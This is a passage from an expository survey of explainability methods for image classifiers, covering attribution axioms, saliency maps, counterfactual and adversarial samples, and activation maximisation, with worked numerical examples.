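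Occlusion also handles the one-feature example, but it fails when either of two features is enough on its own for the full score. If the score is x₁ + x₂, capped at 1, and both features equal 1, removing either one leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both zero. Integrated gradients gives each of them 0.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from axioms because, when an experiment gave a strange result, they could not tell whether the explanation, the model or the unnatural test images were at fault. One axiom, sensitivity, requires a feature to get a non-zero attribution if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and have different scores. Plain gradients violate this axiom in the saturation example. Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires identical attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

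They combine invariance with three axioms that correspond to Shapley's efficiency, dummy and additivity, the last extended to weighted sums of models. The only methods that satisfy all four conditions accumulate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, or average over several such paths. SHAP with a fixed baseline averages over the paths that change one feature at a time, whereas integrated gradients changes all the features together. Both methods give (3.5, 1.5, 0) for the small model.

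Integrated gradients and SHAP can also disagree. Suppose the score is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients attributes the whole one-point increase to x₁, while SHAP attributes half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that every such uniqueness proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. As with SHAP, uniqueness therefore depends on a choice that the axioms do not determine.

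### Choosing a baseline for an image

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between that pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets zero, including those in the fracture lines in the X-ray example. Gradient times input has the same problem if black is coded as zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a gradient-times-input map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

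Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero and no signal of its own. For object recognition they use a black image, although they accept that random noise would also qualify. Two baselines can both score zero and still give different attributions. In the small model, (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both score zero, but the attribution for (1, 1, 1) is (3.5, 1.5, 0) from the first baseline and (5, 0, 0) from the second. Because x₂ is 1 in both the second baseline and the input, x₁ gets all the credit for the interaction.

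*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) describes an earlier remedy, which averages the attributions from black and white baselines, and proposes a method that needs no baseline parameter. Averaging gives black pixels some credit through the white baseline, but a mid-grey pixel is some distance from both baselines, so the average still depends on brightness in a way that may have nothing to do with the object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) connects this problem to the broader question of what it means for a feature to be missing, which SHAP's value functions also have to define.

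### Maps from the network's inner layers

A convolutional network looks for patterns across an image, and each of its feature maps is a grid of numbers showing where one pattern occurs. The last convolutional layer is a useful place to look for an explanation, because its patterns are often recognisable parts of objects and their positions are still known. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), combines these feature maps in two steps:

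αₖ = average over the grid of ∂y/∂Aₖ

L = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

Here y is the class score and Aₖ is the k-th feature map. The first step gives each feature map a weight equal to the average effect that increasing its values has on the class score. The second step adds the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. If two maps have weights 2 and −1, a location where their values are 3 and 1 gets 5, and a location where their values are 1 and 4 gets 0 because its total is −2. A bright region contains patterns that tend to raise the class score.

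In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the result is a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which can locate a cat but not show why the network classifies it as a tiger cat. For finer detail, they multiplied the grid by a map from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network. The combined map highlighted stripes and pointed ears. That detail deserves some caution because Boggust and colleagues class guided backpropagation as insensitive to changes in the model's parameters.

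Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score itself back through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require each layer's relevance values to add up to the score. One rule they give divides the relevance Rₖ of neuron k among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

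Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of input i and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to k. If two inputs contributed 4 and −1 to a neuron with relevance 6, they receive relevances of 8 and −2. A pixel's relevance counts as evidence for the class if it is positive and against it if it is negative.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions almost cancel. For a neuron with relevance 1, contributions of 4 and −3.9 would get relevance scores of 40 and −39. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the technique to microscope images of tissue and, in the final layer, adds 1 to the size of the denominator. This shrinks the scores to about 3.6 and −3.5, but they add up to only 0.09, so most of the relevance is lost.

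Relevance propagation also violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks from the following formulas, which agree for every input because both give zero whenever x₁ is below 1:

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

At the input (3, 1), f and g both score 1. The proportional rule gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, because g subtracts the constant 1 at an earlier layer. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. The proportional rule's discrepancy may be acceptable to someone studying how a network is built, but it is a defect for someone who wants to know how the score depends on the image.

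### Catching a model that relies on the wrong thing

The best argument for saliency maps is that they take little enough computation to run on many images and can reveal a fault that does not show up in accuracy figures. A plain gradient needs one backward pass, and Grad-CAM needs a forward pass and part of a backward pass. Integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 gradient computations. By comparison, Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that following a single ordering of the features in a Shapley calculation takes 10,000 model runs for an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

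Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared two classifiers that both recognised horses accurately in a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Relevance maps for a deep neural network highlighted the horse and rider. Maps for the other classifier, an older design based on Fisher vectors, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

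They then tested what the map suggested by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's predictions but hardly affected the neural network's. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits confirmed that the older classifier relied on the tag, which nobody had suspected before seeing the map.

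A saliency map can also help correct a model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on pictures from an image search to distinguish doctors from nurses. It did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82 per cent accuracy in a later test. Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added more pictures of female doctors and male nurses, the retrained network reached 90 per cent on a more balanced test set.

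Finer maps can also suggest which visual features a network uses. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions had positive values and their interiors had negative ones, which suggested that the network was using the boundary. Boggust and colleagues describe a case in which someone added a watermark to a picture of a salt shaker to make a network classify it as a water jug. Grad-CAM highlighted the watermark as the main reason for the wrong answer.

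Inspecting maps one at a time can still miss a fault. The neural network that correctly used the horse itself to identify horse pictures had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from the padding added to make each picture square, which for aeroplanes was usually plain blue sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected maps from all 20 classes without noticing this, and discovered it only when an algorithm grouped the maps by similarity and the aeroplane maps formed distinct clusters.

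### Which question a map answers

A user who asks why a network labels an image "husky" may want to know why it chose that label over "shih-tzu", or why it detected a dog at all. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies maps by whether they explain a class alone or against an alternative, and by whether the class is narrow, like "husky", or broad, like "dog". Most methods explain one narrow class alone, so a map that highlights fur may help to distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the network classified the animal as a dog and not a cat.

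Gradient methods can be used to answer the comparative question by applying them to the difference between two scores. Suppose the small model has a rival class D with a score of 4x₁. At (1, 1, 1), class C scores 5 and D scores 4. The gradient of C's score is (5, 3, 0), which makes x₁ look more important, but the gradient of C's lead over D is (1, 3, 0). The lead is more sensitive to x₂ because increasing x₁ raises both scores.

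Vision transformers, a newer type of image model, require different techniques. They divide the image into patches and use attention weights to control how much information each patch takes from the others. Elisha and colleagues describe three methods for explaining them. Attention rollout combines the attention weights from all the layers, so a bright patch means that information from it could reach the output through attention. It does not use a class score, so it gives the same map for every class. Transformer Attribution instead propagates relevance back from a chosen class's score, and Iterated Integrated Attributions extends integrated gradients through the network's inner layers.

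Attention weights alone are a poor substitute for attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues made this point about an earlier kind of language model, in which a word could influence the output through the network's memory as well as through attention. Each transformer layer also passes a patch's information forward without using attention, so a patch that is dim in a rollout map may still have a large effect on the class score.

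## The case for counterfactual and adversarial samples: showing what would change the decision

SHAP may show a refused loan applicant that her income pulled her score below the average, but it does not show what income would have been enough. A counterfactual sample gives her that figure. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan on £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision that affects them, contest it or get a better one next time, and argued that none of this requires knowing how the model works.

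A counterfactual is also easy to check, because anyone who can query the model can run it on the changed input. Attributions have no such simple test. In the one-feature example used against SHAP, a large positive value looked like a reason to increase x, although any increase would have lowered the score. A counterfactual search would reject such an increase, because it accepts a changed input only if the model's output has changed as required.

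### A prediction term and a distance term

Training adjusts a model's weights while the data stay fixed. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input x′ to minimise

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the model's output f(x′) is from the desired output y′, and the second measures how far x′ is from the original input x. The search repeatedly increases λ, the weight on the prediction term, until the output is close enough to y′.

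In the small model, s = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂, an input leaves class C when its score falls to 2.5. Suppose the search starts at (1, 1, 1) and the distance is the sum of the absolute changes. With λ = 1, the search stops at x₁ = 0.52, where the score is 2.6, because lowering x₁ further would add more to the distance term than it would remove from the prediction term. With λ = 10, the score is 2.51, and as λ grows, the solution approaches x₁ = 0.5. Lowering x₂ to 1/6 would also bring the score to 2.5, and changing x₃ has no effect. The nearest single-feature counterfactual changes x₁, because x₁ has to move by only 1/2, while x₂ would have to move by 5/6.

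The answer depends on how d measures distance. The sum of absolute changes (the L₁ or Manhattan distance) favours changing few features. Euclidean distance favours spreading the change across features, so the nearest point, about (0.55, 0.84, 1), alters two. Wachter and colleagues recommend the L₁ distance with each feature's change divided by its median absolute deviation, which measures how much that feature usually varies. If this deviation is 0.1 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂, halving x₁ counts as 5 and lowering x₂ to 1/6 counts as only 3.3, so the counterfactual changes x₂ instead.

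They compared distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. Plain Euclidean distance produced absurd answers, including a negative grade average. The weighted L₁ distance kept earlier grades the same and changed only the exam score for three of the five students. For the other two, both black, it also changed their race to white, which shows that the prediction depends on race. But a counterfactual that keeps race the same is not evidence that the network ignores race, since each counterfactual shows only some of the facts a decision depends on.

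### Changes that a person could make

The L₁ distance encourages short explanations but does not guarantee them. *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (Moore, Hammerla and Watkins, 2019) presents CADEX, a method that ranks the features by the size of their gradient entries and lets only the top few change. It can also restrict the direction of a change, so that the bank never advises an applicant to become younger or to have one child fewer. At (1, 1, 1) the small model's gradient is (5, 3, 0), so with a limit of one feature CADEX would change x₁. Skipping x₁ gives the alternative that changes x₂.

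Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that a search guided by gradients in this way may miss the nearest counterfactual. The search finds the nearest one in the small model because the score is linear in each feature taken separately. It could miss it if the score changed quickly near the input and then levelled off.

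An applicant may be unable to act on the nearest counterfactual. One remedy is to offer her several. DiCE, a widely used method, looks for a set of counterfactuals that differ from one another, but someone must then decide which to show.

A loan applicant may make the changes described in a counterfactual and still be refused. Freiesleben imagines an applicant who needs to earn €5,000 more a year and pay off one loan. By the time she manages it she may be five years older, and the model may reject her because of her age, or the bank may have replaced the model. Wachter and colleagues' method treats features as independent, so it ignores side effects such as the change in her age. They defend this by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build, and that a counterfactual can still help someone check her data for errors. Later methods use causal models to search for the smallest action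 that would lead to the desired decision.

Counterfactuals can also test attributions. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) call a feature's value necessary if changing it can change the decision, and sufficient if keeping it preserves the decision whatever happens to the other features. In the small model, the values of x₁ and x₂ are both necessary at (1, 1, 1), but neither is sufficient. On an income dataset and a credit dataset, they could generate more counterfactuals by changing features outside the top three of LIME or SHAP than by changing any of the top three. This may be partly because many more features are outside the top three, so there are more combinations to try. Even so, the result is a reason not to read a high attribution as advice about what to change.

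### When a counterfactual is also an adversarial sample

DeepFool, a standard method of attacking image classifiers, searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its class. Wachter and colleagues remark that the result is "a counterfactual by a different name". The likeness extends to the algorithms, as Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) show in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. If the score has a constant gradient w, then with suitable settings Wachter and colleagues' method, DeepFool and an attack by Carlini and Wagner all make the same change:

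δ = w (t − f(x)) / ‖w‖²

Here t is the target score and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared gradient entries. For the small model at (1, 1, 1), the step is (−0.37, −0.22, 0). It lowers the score only to 2.74 because the gradient is not constant. DeepFool repeats the step from each new point and reaches the boundary near (0.58, 0.76, 1).

Pawelczyk and colleagues also ran the methods on data about incomes, bail decisions and credit, and ranked the features by how much each method changed them. When a counterfactual method and an adversarial method both followed gradients, or both used a generative model, their rankings correlated at between 0.90 and 1.00. To make the comparison fair, they let the counterfactual methods change every feature, including age and similar features that a bank would restrict, so the methods may agree less in practice.

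If the same algorithm can find both kinds of sample, something else must separate them, and Freiesleben proposes the true class. Suppose an expert agrees that inputs in the small model belong to class C only if they score above 2.5. Then (0.5, 1, 1) has left the class, and the model classifies it correctly. If the expert instead counts every input with x₁ above 0.4 as a member, the same model and search still produce this point, but the model misclassifies it, which makes it adversarial.

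Freiesleben therefore requires an adversarial sample to be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. A perfect classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial samples. He also requires a counterfactual to be the nearest input with a different output, whereas an adversarial sample only has to be near enough for the attacker's purpose. The point (0.5, 1, 0) is also outside class C, but showing it would suggest that x₃ had mattered.

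Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard counterfactual and adversarial samples as mathematically equivalent and attribute the difference to what the features mean to people. Wachter and colleagues had attributed it to unsuitable distance measures, which spread small changes over many pixels, and to adversarial images lying slightly outside the space of real ones. Browne and Swift reply that an attack can succeed by changing a single pixel, which explains nothing even though no change could be sparser. They also point out that some adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. In their view, a change of income explains a decision because people know what income is, while the redness of one pixel means nothing to them.

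However, an attack can also change meaningful features. Freiesleben describes an applicant who gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The number of pets is easy to understand, but the false claim doesn't make her more likely to repay. His definition is therefore better for classifying samples, although applying it requires a true label, which the model cannot supply. Browne and Swift's account is more useful for predicting whether anyone will learn something from a sample.

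### Why the nearest change to an image is usually invisible

In a photograph, the search can combine an enormous number of small changes. Suppose a colour photograph has 150,000 input values between 0 and 1, and that near this image the score is roughly linear, with gradient entries that average 0.01 in absolute value. Moving every value by 1/255, a single brightness level, in whichever direction helps would change the score by almost 6 points, and nobody would notice the difference in the image. Turning the dog in the picture into a cat would take much larger changes to thousands of pixels, so a search for the nearest change would favour the imperceptible one.

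Freiesleben adds an explanation based on the training data. Realistic photographs occupy a tiny part of the input space, and those from different classes are usually far apart. An input that is close to a photograph but classified differently therefore probably lies in a region where the classifier had no training examples and its output is unreliable. This is less of a problem for tables of loan applications because they have fewer features, with simpler relationships between them.

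Researchers disagree about what causes adversarial samples. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, as in the calculation above, while Tanay and Griffin argued that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient.

### Using a generative model to keep the picture realistic

Searching only among realistic pictures avoids most of the invisible noise. A generative model learns to turn a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an example like those in its training data. An encoder does the opposite and finds the code z for a given input. C-CHVAE, one of the methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues analyse, changes the code instead of the input. In simplified form, it solves

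minimise ‖δ‖ subject to h(G(z + δ)) ≠ h(x)

where h is the classifier and G is the generator. Its designers built it for tables, but the same approach works for images. Every candidate is an output of G, so the search cannot add noise that G never produces. More recent image methods often use a diffusion model as the generator, which builds up a picture by removing noise in many steps.

Freiesleben describes other ways to find meaningful changes to an image. Van Looveren and Klaise guide the search with prototypes, or typical examples of a class. In one of their images of handwritten digits, a line at the lower left distinguishes a six from a five. Goyal and colleagues use an image from another class to identify the regions that shift the classification.

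The drawback of a generator is that its pictures reflect what it has learned as well as what the classifier has learned. Suppose that x₃ always equals x₂ in the data for the small model. A generator that has learned this pattern produces only points where the two are equal, so if it lowers x₂ to 1/6, it also lowers x₃ to 1/6, and a viewer will think that the classifier uses both. Similarly, a generator trained on photographs where pointed ears usually go with grey fur may change both, even if the classifier responds only to the ears. Undoing one change at a time can show which changes affect the score. In the small model, setting x₃ back to 1 leaves the score at 2.5, so x₃ was irrelevant.

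A realistic picture can also be adversarial. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that C-CHVAE has the same objective as the natural adversarial example attack if both use the same generator and every feature is allowed to change. The generator makes the picture plausible but does not ensure that the classifier has labelled it correctly.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

If we search only for natural-looking changes, we assume that the invisible ones are meaningless. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of them consist of real evidence that people don't perceive. The paper defines a feature as any quantity computed from the input, which need not be a single pixel. If the two classes are labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, and robust if the average stays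 positive after an attacker has made the worst change allowed.

For example, suppose ear shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and a faint texture averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both follow normal distributions, a classifier using only the texture is right 98 per cent of the time, and one using only ear shape is right 84 per cent of the time. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.2 reduces the ear-shape classifier's accuracy to 79 per cent and the texture classifier's to 2 per cent. The texture is useful but not robust, and a classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on it heavily.

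To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. A new network trained on it still achieved good accuracy on unaltered, correctly labelled test pictures.

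In one version, every picture from a given class got the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "frog". A network that learned from what people can see would have called real dogs frogs. A network could classify real dogs correctly only by using what the adversarial changes had added. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment, and its networks also learned to classify ordinary pictures.

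The best reason to treat adversarial samples as explanations is that the noise that changes a classifier's label from "dog" to "cat" may contain what the classifier has learned to use as evidence for cats. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that methods that force explanations to look natural hide features that ordinary classifiers use.

Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not cover every adversarial sample. They call samples that exploit a blind spot in one network "adversarial bugs". To identify these bugs, they train four more networks the same way from different random starting points, then measure how much the altered picture changes the average output of the four. A sample that changes it about as much as switching between two ordinary pictures from the two classes uses features of the data, while a sample that hardly changes it is a bug.

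The two kinds of sample also react differently to small rotations, crops, flips and colour shifts. Standard adversarial samples kept their false label 95 per cent of the time. Samples designed to fool only one network kept it 4 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent returned to the correct class.

Weak attacks produced a sizeable share of bugs, while stronger ones relied mainly on features of the data. This is a problem for explaining a classifier by its nearest adversarial sample, because the smallest changes are the most likely to exploit a quirk of one network. The network's owner may still want to know about such a bug, but it reveals little about what the network has learned about cats. Testing the sample on a few separately trained networks helps to distinguish bugs from features of the data.

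Researchers also dispute what the invisible features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are. It reasons that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, some adversarial noise could become readable with better tools.

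### Classifiers whose changes people can recognise

Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile features. At each step, an attacker makes the worst small change it can find to a training picture, and the network learns to give the correct label anyway. In the cat and dog example, an ordinary classifier does best by giving texture 40 times the weight of ear shape. The smallest change that makes it label a typical cat a dog lowers texture by 0.125 and ear shape by only 0.003. If the attacker can shift each feature by 0.2, the classifier does best by ignoring texture. The smallest change that flips the label now moves ear shape from 1 to 0, which a person could see.

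Real networks show a similar contrast. Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until a network's last hidden layer responded as it did to a chosen training picture. The result still looked more like the starting picture when the network was ordinary, but resembled the chosen picture when the network had been adversarially trained. Tsipras and colleagues had already observed that an ordinary network's gradients can point well away from the direction that separates the classes.

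Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks in the ordinary way on pictures adjusted using the adversarially trained network, and the new networks also resisted attacks. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and found much less protection. Under one standard attack, an adversarially trained network was right 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent for an ordinary network trained on the adjusted pictures. They found that the adjusted pictures still contained fragile features, so a picture that looks right to a person may still contain evidence that only the classifier uses.

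Recognisable changes require a different model, which can be less accurate. In the example, a classifier that ignores the texture is right 84 per cent of the time on unaltered animals, compared with almost 99 per cent for one that uses both features. Ilyas and colleagues conclude more generally that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model unless developers account for this during training. A hospital that already uses an ordinary network could train a second one adversarially and get clearer pictures from it, but those pictures would explain the second network's decisions, not the first's.

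## The case for activation maximisation: generating the input a class score responds to most

Activation maximisation looks for the input that most raises a class score or the output of a single unit inside the network. Unlike an adversarial search, it does not have to stay close to a particular image, so its result describes the model rather than its decision about one case.

### The objective and the search

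Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the method its name and wrote the objective as

x* = arg max h(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, and ρ fixes the length of the input vector so that the search cannot raise the activation by making every value larger. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels, so the solution is its weight vector rescaled to length ρ. With weights (3, 4) and a length of 1, the best input is (0.6, 0.8), which gives an activation of 5.

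Deeper units have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent. They filled an image with random values between 0 and 1, computed the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, and moved the pixels a small step in that direction:

x ← x + η ∂h/∂x

The step size is η, and the network's weights stay fixed. After each step, they rescaled the image to the average length of the training examples, and stopped when the activation no longer rose much. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still gives the same update rule.

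Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to the class scores of a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They replaced the fixed length with a penalty:

maximise S(I) − λ‖I‖²

They had centred the training data, so an image of zeros stood for the average training photograph. The search started from that average, and the penalty was the squared distance from it. Their images showed recognisable parts of objects, with several aspects of a class in one picture.

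When they instead maximised the class probability, which can rise just because the scores of other classes fall, the images were less distinct. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) also got better images by maximising scores, but they suggest that the probability may simply be harder to optimise.

In the small model, s = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂, suppose the random start is (0.5, 0.5, 0.7). The gradient there is (3.5, 1.5, 0), so a step of size 0.1 leads to (0.85, 0.65, 0.7). Two more steps, with each feature capped at 1, lead to (1, 1, 0.7), where the score is at its maximum of 5. The gradient for x₃ is zero throughout, so x₃ keeps its random starting value and appears in the result as if it mattered. A second search from (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) ends at (1, 1, 0.1), and comparing the two results shows that only x₁ and x₂ end at the same values both times.

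### Fooling images

In a large network, a search without a penalty usually produces an unrecognisable picture. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) call such pictures "fooling images" when a network classifies them with high confidence. They followed the gradient until AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave the target class a probability of 99.99 per cent, and most of the resulting images were unrecognisable. Adding a penalty like Simonyan's made the images more recognisable and lowered the average confidence only to 98.6 per cent.

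They also produced fooling images without gradients, using an evolutionary algorithm that changes images at random and keeps the ones that score highest. For a network that reads handwritten digits, this gave patterns resembling television static, with a median confidence of 99.99 per cent after 200 generations. Photograph classes were harder, with a median of only about 22 per cent after 20,000 generations when each pixel could change independently. When the algorithm was restricted to regular patterns, such as stripes and repeated shapes, the median reached 88 per cent after 5,000 generations. Real photographs that AlexNet classified correctly had a median of 87 per cent, so confidence alone would not separate them from the regular patterns.

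Their leading explanation is that a classifier divides the whole input space among its classes, including the vast part with no real photographs. An input can lie deep inside the region for "lion" and still look nothing like a photograph. A model that also estimated how likely an input was to occur could lower its confidence on such inputs, but an ordinary classifier doesn't estimate this.

The search is in effect an adversarial search without the distance term. In the earlier calculation, changing every pixel value by one brightness level changed the score by almost 6 points. If each value could change by half its range and the score stayed linear, the score would change by 750 points. Real networks are not linear over such distances, but the calculation suggests how much patterns that mean nothing to a person can raise a score.

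Many of the regular fooling images contained something characteristic of the class, such as blue water and orange for "starfish" or red stitching on white for "baseball". Nguyen and colleagues showed the evolved ImageNet images to a second network that differed only in its random starting weights. The second network gave the same label as the first to 64 per cent of them, though both networks were at least 99 per cent confident in only 6 per cent. The images seem to mix features that both networks had learned with features specific to the first, much as adversarial samples do.

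When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the ImageNet network with 9,000 fooling images as an extra class, the median confidence score that newly evolved images achieved fell from 88 to 12 per cent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures drawn by the same kind of program into the extra class, so it had partly learned to detect a drawing style. The digit network was still easy to fool after 15 rounds of retraining.

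### Penalties, random shifts and the Fourier basis

Most later methods for activation maximisation keep the search among inputs that resemble real ones, and each relies on an assumption about what real images are like.

Penalising large pixel values relies on the assumption that real images have few extreme values. In their gradient experiments, Nguyen and colleagues implemented the penalty by reducing each pixel's difference from the average image by 1 per cent at each step. This removes differences that the gradient does not keep renewing. In the small model with λ = 1, the penalty reduces x₃ to zero, and the search ends at (1, 1, 0). This removes the leftover random value, but a viewer might now conclude that class C requires x₃ to be absent.

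The noise in unpenalised images consists mostly of high frequencies, or rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. Olah and colleagues trace part of it to layers that skip or pool positions, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. One remedy is to penalise total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, compared with 1 for 0, 0, 1, 1. Another remedy is to blur the image slightly after each step. Both methods suppress sharp changes everywhere, including at the edges of objects, so they weaken genuine outlines along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which blurs but preserves edges, reduces this problem.

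*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new penalties and produced clearer images than earlier versions of the method. Total variation is still in use. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) combines the gradient of the activation with a gradient that reduces total variation.

The search can also shift, rotate or resize the image slightly at random before computing the gradient at each step. This relies on a different assumption, that evidence for a class survives small movements. A fine alternating pattern that adds 4 points to a score in one position may subtract 4 when it moves by one pixel, so on average it adds nothing, whereas a dog's ear still looks like an ear after the same movement. The random changes therefore discourage noise without penalising edges simply for being sharp.

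Olah and colleagues also made the search adjust waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, known as the Fourier basis, with broad waves for large areas of light and shade and fine waves for detail. The search adjusts the strength of each wave and scales the strengths to match real images, which have less energy in the fine waves. Suppose a wave has strength a = wz, where the search adjusts z and w is fixed. A gradient step then changes a by w² times as much as it would if the search adjusted a directly, so a fine wave with w = 0.1 grows at a hundredth of the speed.

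This doesn't change the set of possible images or the highest score, but it makes the search more likely to end at a smooth image. Olah and colleagues are unsure whether to count it as a penalty or as a way to speed up the search, though it reduced fine patterns even without any other remedy. Their full procedure ran for 2,560 steps. At each step, it shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

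### A generator as prior

A stronger remedy makes a generative model produce every candidate, as some counterfactual methods do. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a generator G that had learned to turn the internal activations of an ImageNet classifier called CaffeNet back into photographs. They searched for the code y that solves

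maximise h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

and kept each number in the code within a range set by the activations that real photographs produce. The results looked far more like photographs than earlier ones. Codes from CaffeNet's later, fully connected layers gave coherent objects, while codes from its convolutional layers tended to give repeated fragments.

This method assumes that G can generate whatever the classifier responds to. G generated human and animal faces poorly, so its images for units that respond to faces were worse than those produced with simple penalties. It worked well for a network with CaffeNet's architecture trained to recognise places, but the images were worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet, which have different architectures. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly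 it activated its unit, so a clear image is not evidence of a strong response.

As with generated counterfactuals, part of the result may come from the prior and not the classifier. The value of x₃ in the small model comes entirely from the search:

| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| No penalty, x₃ starting at 0.7 | (1, 1, 0.7) |
| Penalty on size | (1, 1, 0) |
| Penalty on differences between neighbours | (1, 1, 1) |
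| Generator that has learned that x₃ equals x₂ | (1, 1, 1) |

Nguyen and colleagues maintain that the overall structure of the objects in their generated images comes from the classifier, not the generator. Olah and colleagues are more cautious and note that a learned prior may make it unclear where a detail came from.

Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, warn that viewers may blame the classifier for blur or distortion that the generator caused. Their method reconstructs an image from a classifier's internal activations. They compare its output with that of a reference network of the same design, trained only to copy images, and attribute only the differences to the classifier. They list generator-based activation maximisation among the methods that have no such check.

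### Matching the statistics of real images

Two methods published since 2023 restrict the image without a generator. MACO, by Fel and colleagues (2023), fixes the magnitude spectrum (the strength of each wave in the image) and lets the search change only the position of each wave. This prevents fine waves from growing, which the Fourier method above only slows. It also assumes that one spectrum suits every class, though a picture of a chain-link fence needs more fine detail than one of a clear sky. VITAL (2025) instead steers the search towards images whose features inside the network have the same statistics as those of real images. This targets fooling images more directly, but the result depends on which real images the user supplies.

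Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, place both methods within activation maximisation and criticise the whole family for looking for a single peak, which may be unlike typical images. Their alternative draws many samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is the distribution of natural images, s(x) is the activation and β sets how strongly the activation counts. They prove that, among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A diffusion model stands in for p and generates the samples.

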